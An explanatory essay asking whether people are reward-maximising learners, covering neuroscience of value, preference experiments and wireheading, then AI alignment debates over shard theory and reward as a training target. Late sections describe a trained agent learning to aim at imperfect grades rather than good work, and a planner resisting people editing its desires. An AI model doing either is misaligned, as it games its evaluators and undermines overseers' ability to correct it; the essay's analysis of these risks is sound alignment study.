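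In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues had people in a brain scanner build up two assets, knowing that their earnings depended on the smaller one. Their choices depended on what was on offer and which asset they were short of. This supports the idea that value depends on distance from a goal. But the payment rule set that goal, and the assets were means to money, so the study can't show that people treat their own goals the same way.

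### What a changing reward function can predict

Someone who believes that people are RL agents can accept all of this. The learning rule works for any reward function, so a girl whose reward function changes at sixteen is still learning from reward. If we include her goals in the description of her situation, the function needn't change. "Lamb stew, while trying to eat no meat" then has its own fixed reward, just as "salt lever while short of salt" did for the rats. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) agree that the standard theory easily accommodates internal rewards, but point out that it doesn't specify where they come from.

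This defence saves the learning claim but makes the structure claim much less informative. An observer who knows only that the girl finds reaching her goals rewarding can't predict how she will respond to lamb without knowing what those goals are. He could ask her, but inferring them from her meals would raise the same problem as inferring a set point for company from behaviour.

Someone testing the structure claim must also decide in advance which features of a person's situation count, which is hard to do. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that the relevant features also depend on the person's goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to notice which taxis are free. They conclude that living things typically have no true reward function or description of the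 situation apart from their current goals.

We could restore the predictions by assuming that evolution supplied a single fixed reward for reaching whatever goal a person has adopted. But an agent with only that reward should adopt the easiest goals it can find. People do tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, but they also choose hard goals, such as running a marathon. Any extra reward for difficult or worthwhile goals would need its own explanation.

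Molinaro and Collins suggest that people choose goals by their expected value, which they learn from experience, planning and seeing what others pursue. But in their theory, goals also determine what people value, and they admit that the theory "can become somewhat circular". They think the circularity might help explain habits and addiction. Rigoli and Lennon's account avoids some of this problem, because an observer can find out whom a child imitates and what her society punishes before seeing what she comes to want.

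A changing reward function also makes it unclear what the agent should maximise. The girl is fifteen when she thinks about giving up meat, and has perhaps sixty years of meals ahead of her. Her present reward function scores a future without lamb as a loss, but the one she would have after giving up meat scores it as a gain. The formula for the return doesn't specify which function to use for those meals, so telling her to maximise her return doesn't tell her whether to give up meat.

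We can still make some predictions about the girl. Rigoli thinks experience is unlikely to erase the value of innate rewards, so she will still want food. Once she has given up meat, the learning loop can help predict how quickly she will learn to cook without it. But the loop can't predict from her evolved drives alone that she would give up meat.

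## Do people trade their goals off as a single maximiser would?

The girl who gave up meat changed what she wanted between the ages of four and sixteen. The structure claim could still be true of her at any given time, if her choices then fitted a single scale. Economists look for such a scale by offering people different kinds of goods and measuring how much of one they will give up for another. Many neuroscientists also expect to find the scale in the brain. According to their common-currency hypothesis, the brain gives each option, whether food, money or company, a number for its overall worth and picks the one with the highest number.

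### What is a mug worth?

Monkeys will trade one juice for another. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, we can infer that a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which researchers inferred values this way and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Electrically stimulating the region could bias the choice.

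FitzGerald, Seymour and Dolan (2009), in *The Role of Human Orbitofrontal Cortex in Value Comparison for Incommensurable Objects*, put sixteen people in a brain scanner and had them choose between goods and £1 to £25 in cash. The goods were mugs, USB keys, boxes of chocolates and boxes of luxury biscuits, in bundles of one to three. In one session, each person made 252 choices about what to receive. In another, they already had £25 and the goods, and made 252 choices about what to give up. The choices had real consequences, because at the end one from each session was picked by raffle ticket and the experimenters carried it out.

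For each bundle, the researchers plotted how often a person took the cash at each amount and fitted an S-shaped curve. They defined the bundle's price as the amount at which the person took the cash half the time. The curves fitted closely, with an average R² of 0.945, where 1 is a perfect fit. Prices did not differ significantly between gaining and losing. People took longer to choose when the two offers were close in value, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the difference in value between the offers.

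Other studies have found similar signals for other rewards. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) pooled brain-imaging results and concluded that the main area representing value on a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline.

But the price experiment does not fully test the structure claim. Every choice had money on one side. If someone prices a mug at £7 and a box of chocolates at £5, a single scale implies that she will take the mug over the chocolates, but nobody in the scanner faced that choice. The researchers also had to drop one participant whose choices were too inconsistent to yield prices. And people see all four goods priced in shops, which makes a common scale unusually easy to apply.

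### Choosing without prices

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain can compute values on a common scale but usually doesn't. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry but may not know any. Similarly, a buyer may choose as if she had a price for everything, even if she doesn't.

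Someone looking for a flat, for example, could compare the candidates one feature at a time and take the one that wins on most features. People in laboratory studies do tend to look at information in this order, checking one feature across all the options before moving to the next feature. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, show what can happen as a result. Their example has three flats, ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on three features:

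| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, and flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent. But flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size, so the preferences form a cycle, and giving each flat a single score cannot reproduce them. The same kind of cycle can arise when three voters rank three candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown conclude that some inconsistency is inevitable if people have only a ranking on each feature and no common unit.

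An agent can also learn from reward without storing a value for each action. In a design called the actor-critic, a "critic" estimates how good each situation is, and its prediction errors strengthen or weaken an "actor's" tendencies to take each action. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then collects as much juice as possible, but you can't tell from these tendencies that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

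Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the common currency was used earlier, during learning. The actor could settle on three drops only because the learning process had compared one, two and three drops on a single scale. If the actions had produced food and safety, the learning process would have had to compare those on the same scale too. This is a fair point about learning, but accepting it means giving up the idea that people consult the scale whenever they choose.

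Butlin points out in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people probably learn values through several systems, and that if these use different reward functions, a person has no unique reward function. Sripada answers that the brain can rate the systems themselves on a single scale. Suppose planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while habit favours B without assigning values. The two outputs have no common unit, but the brain can still estimate which system is more worth following from each one's past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. In support, he cites experiments in which people planned more when more was at stake, but only in tasks where planning produced better results.

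Brain recordings are ambiguous. A cell that encodes an option's value should respond to that option the same way whatever the alternative. But in the experiment that first found value-related cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, responses to a reward were weak when the alternative was better and strong when it was worse. The signal that FitzGerald and colleagues found in people was also a difference between two offers, so it may be the result of a comparison rather than its input. More recently, Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tracked monkeys' eyes as the animals chose between options with several features. Cells encoded the value of the feature the monkey was attending to, independently of the same option's other features. Damaging or silencing the region hasn't settled the matter either,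 because studies have found conflicting effects on choice, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value in a common unit, they should respond to two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice much as they respond to one offer of 0.10 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen the two small offers together. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. The test suits tiny drops of juice better than mugs, because people in FitzGerald's scanning study valued bundles at less than the sum of their contents. Even a brain that encoded value perfectly in a common unit would therefore fail if the experimenters added up the values of the separate mugs.

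The structure claim is about choices, whatever the cells encode. A brain could choose consistently without assigning values to its options, as the actor with the four actions does. It could also assign values and still choose inconsistently, if those values kept changing.

### When the price depends on the company

People's preference for a symbol that was the better of its pair can even lead them to choose a loss over a gain. In another experiment that Molinaro and Collins reanalysed, 60 people learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won a point 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. In another, the better symbol lost a point 25% of the time and the worse one 75%. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, people tended to prefer the better losing symbol, which lost a quarter of a point on average, to the worse winning symbol, which won a quarter of a point on average.

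Hayden and Niv cite a similar result as evidence that people learn which symbol to pick and not what it is worth. A defender of stored values can reply that people do store a number, but stretch it to fit the range of each pair:

rescaled value = (average − lowest outcome) / (highest outcome − lowest outcome)

This gives the worse winner a value of (0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.25 and the better loser a value of (−0.25 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 0.75, so the loser is valued more highly. The bonus for reaching a goal, which Molinaro and Collins favour, has a similar effect. Either way, the value people learn for a symbol depends on the alternatives it appeared with, so it doesn't measure the symbol's worth on one scale.

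Preferences also shift when people can see all the options at once. In Sripada's example, job candidate A is strong on personality and candidate B on work ethic, and people choose them about equally often. When the list also includes S, who is slightly better than A on personality and slightly worse on work ethic, people choose A much less often but B almost as often as before. Psychologists call this the similarity effect.

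The obvious defence is that people have one ranking and apply it with some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the version that AI researchers use most often to infer what people want from what they do. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B depends only on their utilities, so adding S can't change it. If all three candidates are equally good, each should get a third of the choices. Instead, B keeps about half and A drops to about a quarter. This kind of noise can't explain the similarity effect at any value of β.

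Limited attention can produce this pattern. Suppose people think about one feature at a time, work ethic half the time and personality the other half. B wins when they think about work ethic. When they think about personality, A and S are both well ahead of B and so close to each other that noise decides between them. B therefore gets half the choices, and A and S get a quarter each. Sripada describes a model of this kind, in which small advantages accumulate on a common scale until one option reaches a threshold.

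Walasek and Brown prefer another explanation, that people judge options by "covering values", such as value as a teacher or as a researcher, with no higher scale connecting them. Suppose one academic has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while another has 40 and 7. A committee can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but on this view it can't say whether a 22-point lead in citations outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. Preferences shift, on this view, when the context brings a different covering value to mind. Walasek and Brown predict that context effects would disappear if an experimenter told phone buyers to care only about battery life. But the attention model predicts the same result, since buyers would then attend to only one feature, so the experiment wouldn't distinguish the two theories.

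Sripada accepts that choices like these violate the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, and argues that the brain can have a common currency without meeting them, but the structure claim requires them. If a manager favours A until S applies, and then favours B, no fixed scores for A and B can explain both choices, even if her brain adds up their merits in a common unit each time. She could still have a stable ranking that she would follow if she weighed every feature properly. In that case, the effects should shrink as people deliberate for longer, and the structure claim would describe what she would choose on reflection, not what she does choose.

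### Things people won't sell

Pain is hard to price, and Walasek and Brown report that what people will pay for relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. People seem to find some other trades offensive even to consider. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. People thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he decided to save the boy. But they thought better of him for deliberating when he had to choose between two boys who both needed the transplant. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against a secular one, and the second a tragic trade-off, because both values are sacred.

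The experiment measures what people think of someone else, and they can disapprove without giving anything up themselves. People who condemn the administrator may still trade safety against other goals when nobody is watching, as a mother does when she drives her son to a birthday party. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whose view Walasek and Brown discuss, imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. Treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, and Baron concludes that such trade-offs are difficult in practice but not impossible in principle.

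Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule could lead to the same decision without any trade-off. The pregnant woman might, for instance, ignore any added risk to the pregnancy below one in 1,000 and then consider only her own health. We could test this by varying how dangerous the infection is. If she is trading one risk against the other, she will accept a higher risk of miscarriage when the infection is more dangerous, but if she is following the rule, her limit will stay at one in 1,000.

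Offering people money can make them refuse a deal more firmly. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. Some participants believed their side should never give up what the deal required, such as land, whatever the benefits. Adding a material incentive to the deal increased these participants' support for violent opposition to it. Their opposition fell when the deal instead included a symbolic concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values.

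This makes no sense on a simple scale of value, because adding money to a deal should not make it worse. It can make sense if the scale also counts what taking the money means to the settler. Suppose the deal is worth −10 to him, the money +3, and being someone who sold the land −8. The deal with money then scores −15, so he likes it less than the deal alone. Part of the −8 may be concern for appearances, since a person who wavers over a sacred value risks being judged as Tetlock's participants judged the administrator. People may also call something priceless as a bargaining tactic.

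These readings make the refusals compatible with a single ranking, though, as usual, an observer has to know in advance which offers will count as insults. They also fit the finding that a symbolic concession reduced opposition. If land had absolute priority for these people, the concession should have made no difference, so they were apparently willing to weigh the land against something, though not against money. The deals were hypothetical, however, so the study can't show what anyone would have accepted in a real negotiation.

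### Two careers and a small rise

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one as a vet in a country town and one as a violinist in a city orchestra. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither. The vet's practice then offers her another £500 a year, and she prefers this to the practice's original offer. If she had found the two original jobs equally good, she should now prefer the vet's job to the orchestra. But she is as torn as before, so she can't have found them equally good.

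Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it is right, the original vet's job was neither better nor worse than the orchestra, nor equally good, and her preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such a case a preferential gap. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

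The main alternative is that she has a complete ranking but knows it only imprecisely. Suppose she can judge the difference between the jobs only with a typical error of £10,000 a year. If they are in fact equal, an extra £500 raises the chance that the vet's job looks better from 50% to only about 52%, so it is unsurprising that she still feels torn. But an agent that maximises expected value acts on its best estimates even when it is unsure, so if its estimates of the two jobs were level, it would take the extra £500. This reading can therefore explain her hesitation only if she has not yet arrived at a best estimate, or if the orchestra is already ahead by at least £500 and she hasn't noticed.

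Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental papers as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. In one, from 2019, the economists Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had people choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. As the known odds improve step by step, someone with a complete ranking should be indifferent at one step at most. Many participants left the choice to chance at several steps. This is an experimental version of the small-improvement argument, and it has the same weakness as the argument from the father's ticket. Some people may like to randomise between a known and an unknown risk, which would violate independence but not completeness.

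A gap in a ranking needn't mean that two goals can't be traded off at all. Among the alternatives to a single utility that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list is a list of scores. Suppose the woman can see two reasonable ways of weighing security against music, and prefers one job to another only if it scores higher on both. Suppose also that every £500 of salary adds a point to each score:

| | Score if security counts for more | Score if music counts for more |
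|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 50 | 60 |
| Vet | 70 | 40 |
| Vet with £500 more | 71 | 41 |
| Vet with £10,500 more | 91 | 61 |

The small rise makes the vet's job better than it was, but not better than the orchestra. The large rise makes it better than the orchestra too. For rises in the vet's pay, the gap in her preferences is therefore about £10,000 wide. If the pay went up £500 at a time, she would stay undecided until the rises added up to about that much, and then take the vet's job because the money would make up for the music.

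Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate options by several separate standards, try to combine the results on one scale for that choice, and then decide. The second step can succeed for one choice and fail for another. This seems to describe people better than either extreme in the dispute over the common currency. When trading mugs for biscuits, people quickly find an exchange rate and keep to it, so a single reward function predicts their choices well. Between two careers, they may find only a range of acceptable rates, and a small gain in one goal won't change their choice. They may refuse to trade a sacred value for money, but reconsider if the other side offers something it also holds sacred.

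## Do people pursue reward itself, and what would that show about artificial agents?

The woman torn between an orchestra and a vet's practice might want the same thing from both jobs, the reward each would bring her. The target claim is that all wanting is like this. The father's drug, which would bring him relief while his baby went on crying, is a test of that claim. Addictive drugs and electrodes in the brain are cruder tests of it. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent gets the reward signal directly, without the outcomes that normally produce it.

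### Signal, pleasure and desire

"Reward" can refer to a drop of juice, the brain signal that drives learning when the juice arrives, or the pleasure of drinking it. Butlin separates these meanings because he wants to know whether an AI that served people's reward functions would give them good lives. He takes from Andrew Barto the view that the RL agent is a homunculus, a little person inside the mind, because the rest of the brain counts as its environment and supplies its reward. On this view, a life spent under brain stimulation could be very rich in reward.

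Butlin understands a person's reward function as her innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable when she learns. Food, sex and some kinds of company have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. A life high in reward would contain plenty of food and little suffering. It would also contain real friends, if only real friends can supply the rewards of company. Progress in learning may be rewarding too, in which case such a life would include some knowledge and skill.

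The relation between pleasure and reward is less clear. If they are the same thing, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, even a simulated one. If pleasure is a reward signal, or only one kind of reward, a very pleasant life need not be highly rewarding. Butlin separates desires from both, and groups them with intentions and beliefs about what is good. These are attitudes of the whole person, whereas the values in an RL model are quantities inside the person's learning system.

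The philosopher Timothy Schroeder ties desire to the learning signal much more closely. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, explain his theory with a dancing couple. Ella moves her left foot forward, Louis moves his right foot back, and she smiles. In Louis's brain, registering her smile directly makes a positive learning signal more likely. The signal strengthens the link between seeing her step and making his own, so he will probably do the same next time. On Schroeder's reward theory of desire, wanting something for its own sake consists in having a reward system arranged this way, so that representing the thing makes a positive learning signal more likely.

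So Louis wants Ella to smile. He doesn't want the learning signal, unless thinking about that signal produces another one. The theory explains wanting in terms of reward, but it implies that most people don't pursue reward itself. It also implies that the father wants the baby to be comforted if registering her comfort directly produces a learning signal, and that he wants his own relief if noticing his relief directly produces one, so he may want both.

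A patient whose brain can no longer learn but who still asks for water is an awkward case for the theory. He seems to want the water, although no learning signal will follow. The standard functionalist view, which Altehenger and colleagues also describe, accounts for him more easily, because it holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.

### Wanting without liking

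The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that wanting and liking can separate. If people were after pleasure, they should want things roughly as much as they like them. Berridge measures liking in rats by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube-feeding. But sugar on the tongue still made them lick their lips as much as before.

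Wanting can also rise without liking. In an experiment Berridge and Elliot Valenstein published in 1991, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but it also made them gape more often at the taste of sugar. Similarly, the rats in the salt experiment gnawed a lever they had associated only with a disgusting taste.

Drugs produce a similar split between wanting and liking in people. In another 1991 study, men who had formerly misused opioids worked for injections of a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, although they reported no more effect from the morphine than from the placebo. Robinson and Berridge think addiction involves a lasting increase in the brain's response to drugs and their cues, so that a person may crave a drug more and more while liking it no better.

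In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever for pulses of current to certain parts of the brain, and some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour. A few human patients have done something comparable. In 1986, doctors described a woman with an electrode to treat chronic pain who spent whole days stimulating herself and neglected her family. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back.

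These cases show that people are not immune to wireheading, but they are weaker evidence that reward was what everyone wanted all along. The mice that learned to press for dopamine had no desire to press before the experiment, and an electrode that reinforces pressing can create that desire without revealing an older one. The woman's pleas to her relatives also show that she still wanted other things while the device was driving her behaviour. The cases don't favour pleasure as the underlying goal either, since the morphine volunteers worked for something that gave them no noticeable pleasure.

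### Who would plug in?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they chose. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Most people do refuse. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put a version of the choice to students, 84% preferred real life. But many who refuse worry that the machine might break down or that their families would miss them, and some may simply prefer the life they already have.

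Felipe De Brigard tested this last possibility in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now leave. He told each group something different about the real life awaiting them.

| What awaits outside | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| No information | 46% |
| Life in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
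| Life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, most of the people told that their real life was in prison should have chosen to leave the machine. If only the quality of experience mattered, most of those told that they were rich in Monaco should have left, but half stayed. Attachment to a familiar life therefore seems to explain part of the refusal in Nozick's original version. Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. A small majority, 55%, thought the stranger should choose the machine.

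These were small samples of students answering questions about an impossible device, so the exact figures matter little. The large shifts between versions suggest that people weigh reality against pleasant experience and against what they are used to, as they would weigh any competing goals. The machine also tests claims about pleasure more than claims about reward. Someone who enters it to experience raising children has chosen experiences with a particular content, and might have no interest in an electrode that produced only a learning signal.

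### How reward can train an agent that doesn't want it

In the essay series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target and explains why an agent can learn from reward without making it the goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The father's choice about the drug is an example of the choice in this definition.

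The argument starts from what reward does to an agent in one common family of algorithms, policy gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the update after an action is:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable parameters, R is the reward that followed, and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇log π(a|s) makes that action more likely.

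Suppose a robot has a single parameter, θ, and picks up litter with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it picks up half the litter it meets. The gradient after picking something up is 1 minus the probability, or 0.5. If a person then gives it a reward of 1 and α is 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 0.73. The reward only scaled the change in θ, and the robot didn't need to represent it.

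In a larger network, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. If the robot reached out because its camera showed litter in the middle of the picture, the update strengthens the connection between seeing litter there and reaching out. It can strengthen a thought such as "this will earn me reward" only if the robot had that thought and it contributed to the action. Turner sees no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. If the litter was always in a blue room, the robot could just as easily have learned to pursue blue walls.

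Suppose the robot becomes clever enough to understand that a button delivers the reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing, so it would end up pressing it again and again while litter piled up. But training has left the robot with motives that concern litter, and pressing is a bad plan by those motives. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason, because they come to care about things like dogs and can see that a wireheaded version of themselves wouldn't look after one.

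Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms converge on the policy that collects the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every situation again and again. Turner points out that if people explored this way, anyone for whom cocaine would be extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it. A real agent that tried everything would soon be dead. The robot might still hit the button by accident early on, before it can foresee anything, so Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can.

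Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then it will earn the same reward whether it pursues reward, the goal or red objects.

Critics of the essay answered that the match is never perfect in practice. Suppose people grade an agent's work, and the grade agrees with the true quality in 95 cases out of 100. In the other five, bad work that looks good gets the mark and good work doesn't. An agent that aims at good work earns 95 points and one that aims at the grade earns 100, so over a long enough training run the updates should favour the second. This seems right, and it is the most serious problem for Turner's argument, but its force depends on how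 large the gap is and what the agent already wants when it meets the five bad cases. An agent that can foresee those cases may avoid them, and features of the algorithm that favour one kind of policy could outweigh a small difference in score.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a different difficulty for Turner's claim, which he limited to model-free methods, those that adjust a policy without building a separate model of the world to plan with. A model-free method can still produce a network that contains a planner, and the planner may pursue reward. Suppose each training episode is a new game whose rules the agent can learn only from the score. A fixed taste for litter or red objects wouldn't help, but a policy that tries to raise the score would do well in every game. Conversely, a method with an explicit model may produce an agent that doesn't optimise reward, so we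 can't tell from the type of algorithm alone whether an agent will pursue reward.

Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood in 2022 how pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began. He now says that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts, so the question has to be tested by experiments on trained systems.

### Many influences in place of one goal

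If reward strengthens whatever was happening in a learner when it arrived, and different things happen in different situations, the learner should develop a collection of tendencies rather than a single aim. This is the idea behind shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner developed to explain human values. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

The theory begins with how little the genome can specify. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope says that the genome sets the general layout of a newborn's cortex, but that this layout contains little information about behaviour. Genes can attach value to sweetness, warmth or pain, which simple circuits can detect, but not to a grandmother or a promise, because the brain has to learn those concepts first. The child's cortex acquires them by learning to predict what she will see and hear,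 and crude rewards can then attach value to them.

When the girl with the lamb stew was four, the taste of fat and salt would have strengthened an influence like "when the pot is on the table, hold out the bowl". Her grandmother's smiles would have strengthened another, triggered by seeing her grandmother, that leads the girl to do what pleases her. By sixteen, the thought of animals triggers a third influence, which leads her to avoid eating lamb. At her grandmother's table all three are active, and she chooses the plan with the most support from them, which may be to eat the potatoes and praise the cooking. In a burger bar with friends, a different set would be active. On this account, she refuses a pill that would give her the pleasure of all these things because most of her active influences concern animals, people and food, and few of them lead her towards taking the pill.

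Pope says that such values affect both which plans occur to a person and how she ranks those plans. Someone who has to get his mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out. It doesn't occur to him that an explosion could throw her body through the window, though that would also get her out. Other people help decide which of these tendencies a person regards as her values. She might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but not one that made her a worse friend.

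Shard theory fits much of what people do, including choices that change with the setting, but such a fit is fairly easy to achieve. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo complains that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, because its content is close to what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. To answer him, its defenders would have to predict, before seeing the behaviour, which influences a given history of rewards produces and how strong each one is. Nate Soares objects separately that such a bundle of influences wouldn't survive in a more capable agent.

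### A planner that sees the drug coming

Turner's robot has no explicit planning mechanism, but people do plan. An agent that plans by predicting reward seems much more likely to aim at reward, though Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even this kind of agent need not do so.

He divides the agent into two parts. One is a planner, which has a model of the world and desires for things in that model. The other is a simple updating process, which he calls a demon, that edits the desires. If the planner values something at 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon makes whatever the planner had in mind less desirable. Together, the two parts behave like a reward-maximising system. The planner alone just pursues what it currently wants, and it can want only things it has a concept of.

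One of those concepts may be the reward signal. Byrnes says a planner has a weak wireheading drive if it wants more reward, other things being equal, and a strong one if it wants nothing else. He thinks nearly all people have at most the weak kind, but warns that feelings of pleasure are not quite the same as the reward signal in the learning rule.

He gives several reasons why the drive may stay weak. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the reward, the signal comes too late to get much of it. The brain may also favour simple sensory predictors over abstract ones. His most interesting reason is blocking, the effect that keeps rats from learning about the added sound. Once one thing predicts a reward well, later predictors get no credit for it. For example, a child learns early that sweets bring reward, and years later that they also cause certain activity in her brain.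 By then the sweets already predict a reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the thought of brain activity gets no credit.

This protection depends on how well the first predictor works. Suppose half the sweets are stale and bring a reward of only 0.5. The value of a sweet settles at 0.75, and each one leaves an error of +0.25 or −0.25. An idea that tracked the reward more closely than "sweet" does could gain credit from those errors. It might be the idea of a fresh sweet, which is harmless, or the idea of the signal. So Byrnes's account has the same weak point as Turner's, in cases where reward and its usual source do not match.

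The planner can also foresee how the learning process will change it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind a lot if he gradually stopped loving his children. A person who expects a drug to make her stop caring about something that important has a reason to refuse it now, even if she believes she would be delighted with it afterwards. If she never takes it, the learning process can't make her want it.

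This much foresight helps a planner avoid drugs but is less welcome in a machine, because the machine would by default try to stop anything from editing its desires, including the people training it. Byrnes therefore hopes for a planner that comes to approve of the editing. He also thinks it would be unwise to control a robot with an actual reward button, though he leaves open whether the robot would want to grab it.

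### Three comparisons between people and machines

Turner and Byrnes both draw conclusions about artificial agents from the human case. How far this is justified depends on which of the processes that shape people we compare with training. Writers on alignment have compared training with evolution, learning within a lifetime, and culture.

**Evolution and training.** Evolution and AI training both keep what scores well without any understanding of it. Evolution favoured passing on genes, but it produced people who don't aim to do that and who use contraception, for example. Turner uses evolution to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, and one counterexample is enough to show this. Others have used it to predict that a trained AI will probably have goals its makers didn't intend, which requires a much closer match between evolution and training.

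Evolution and AI training are not closely matched. Evolution selects genomes, which specify the brain's starting layout and its rewards but can't record what a person learned, whereas training changes the network that acts. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness that could have become a goal, while an AI may understand reward well during training. Finally, what selection favours keeps changing, whereas the criterion for training an image classifier stays the same throughout. In sooty English cities, for example, dark moths replaced pale ones, and pale ones returned when the air cleared.

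The history can also be read another way. Selection gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and most people still have all three. People limited family size long before modern contraception, and foragers generally had fewer children than farmers. On this reading, people still pursue roughly what selection built into them, which suggests that trained goals might last. Since the analogy between evolution and AI training can support opposite predictions, it is a poor guide to either. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also rejects using the analogy to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because that prediction assumes training must build an inner learner that improves much faster than training does.

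Learning from reward over a person's lifetime is a better match for RL training. In both cases, reward adjusts the system that makes the decisions, and the evidence on dopamine suggests that brains and algorithms compute similar prediction errors. If learning from reward has left most people caring about other things, such as children and dogs, perhaps it will also leave machines with goals other than reward.

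Critics reply that human brains contain much besides reward learning. Evolution could shape the rewards, their timing and other mechanisms in the brain, so it may have had ways to make people care about the world that an engineer's algorithm lacks. One critic supposed that even if RL agents usually end up caring about reward, people would still have had an 80% chance of caring about the world because of everything else in their brains. Finding that people do care about the world would then multiply the odds of the rival hypothesis, that RL agents don't usually end up caring about reward, by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. That would raise a 50% credence to only 56%. A defender of the argument guessed 20% instead, which allows a factor of up to 5 and a credence of up to 83%.

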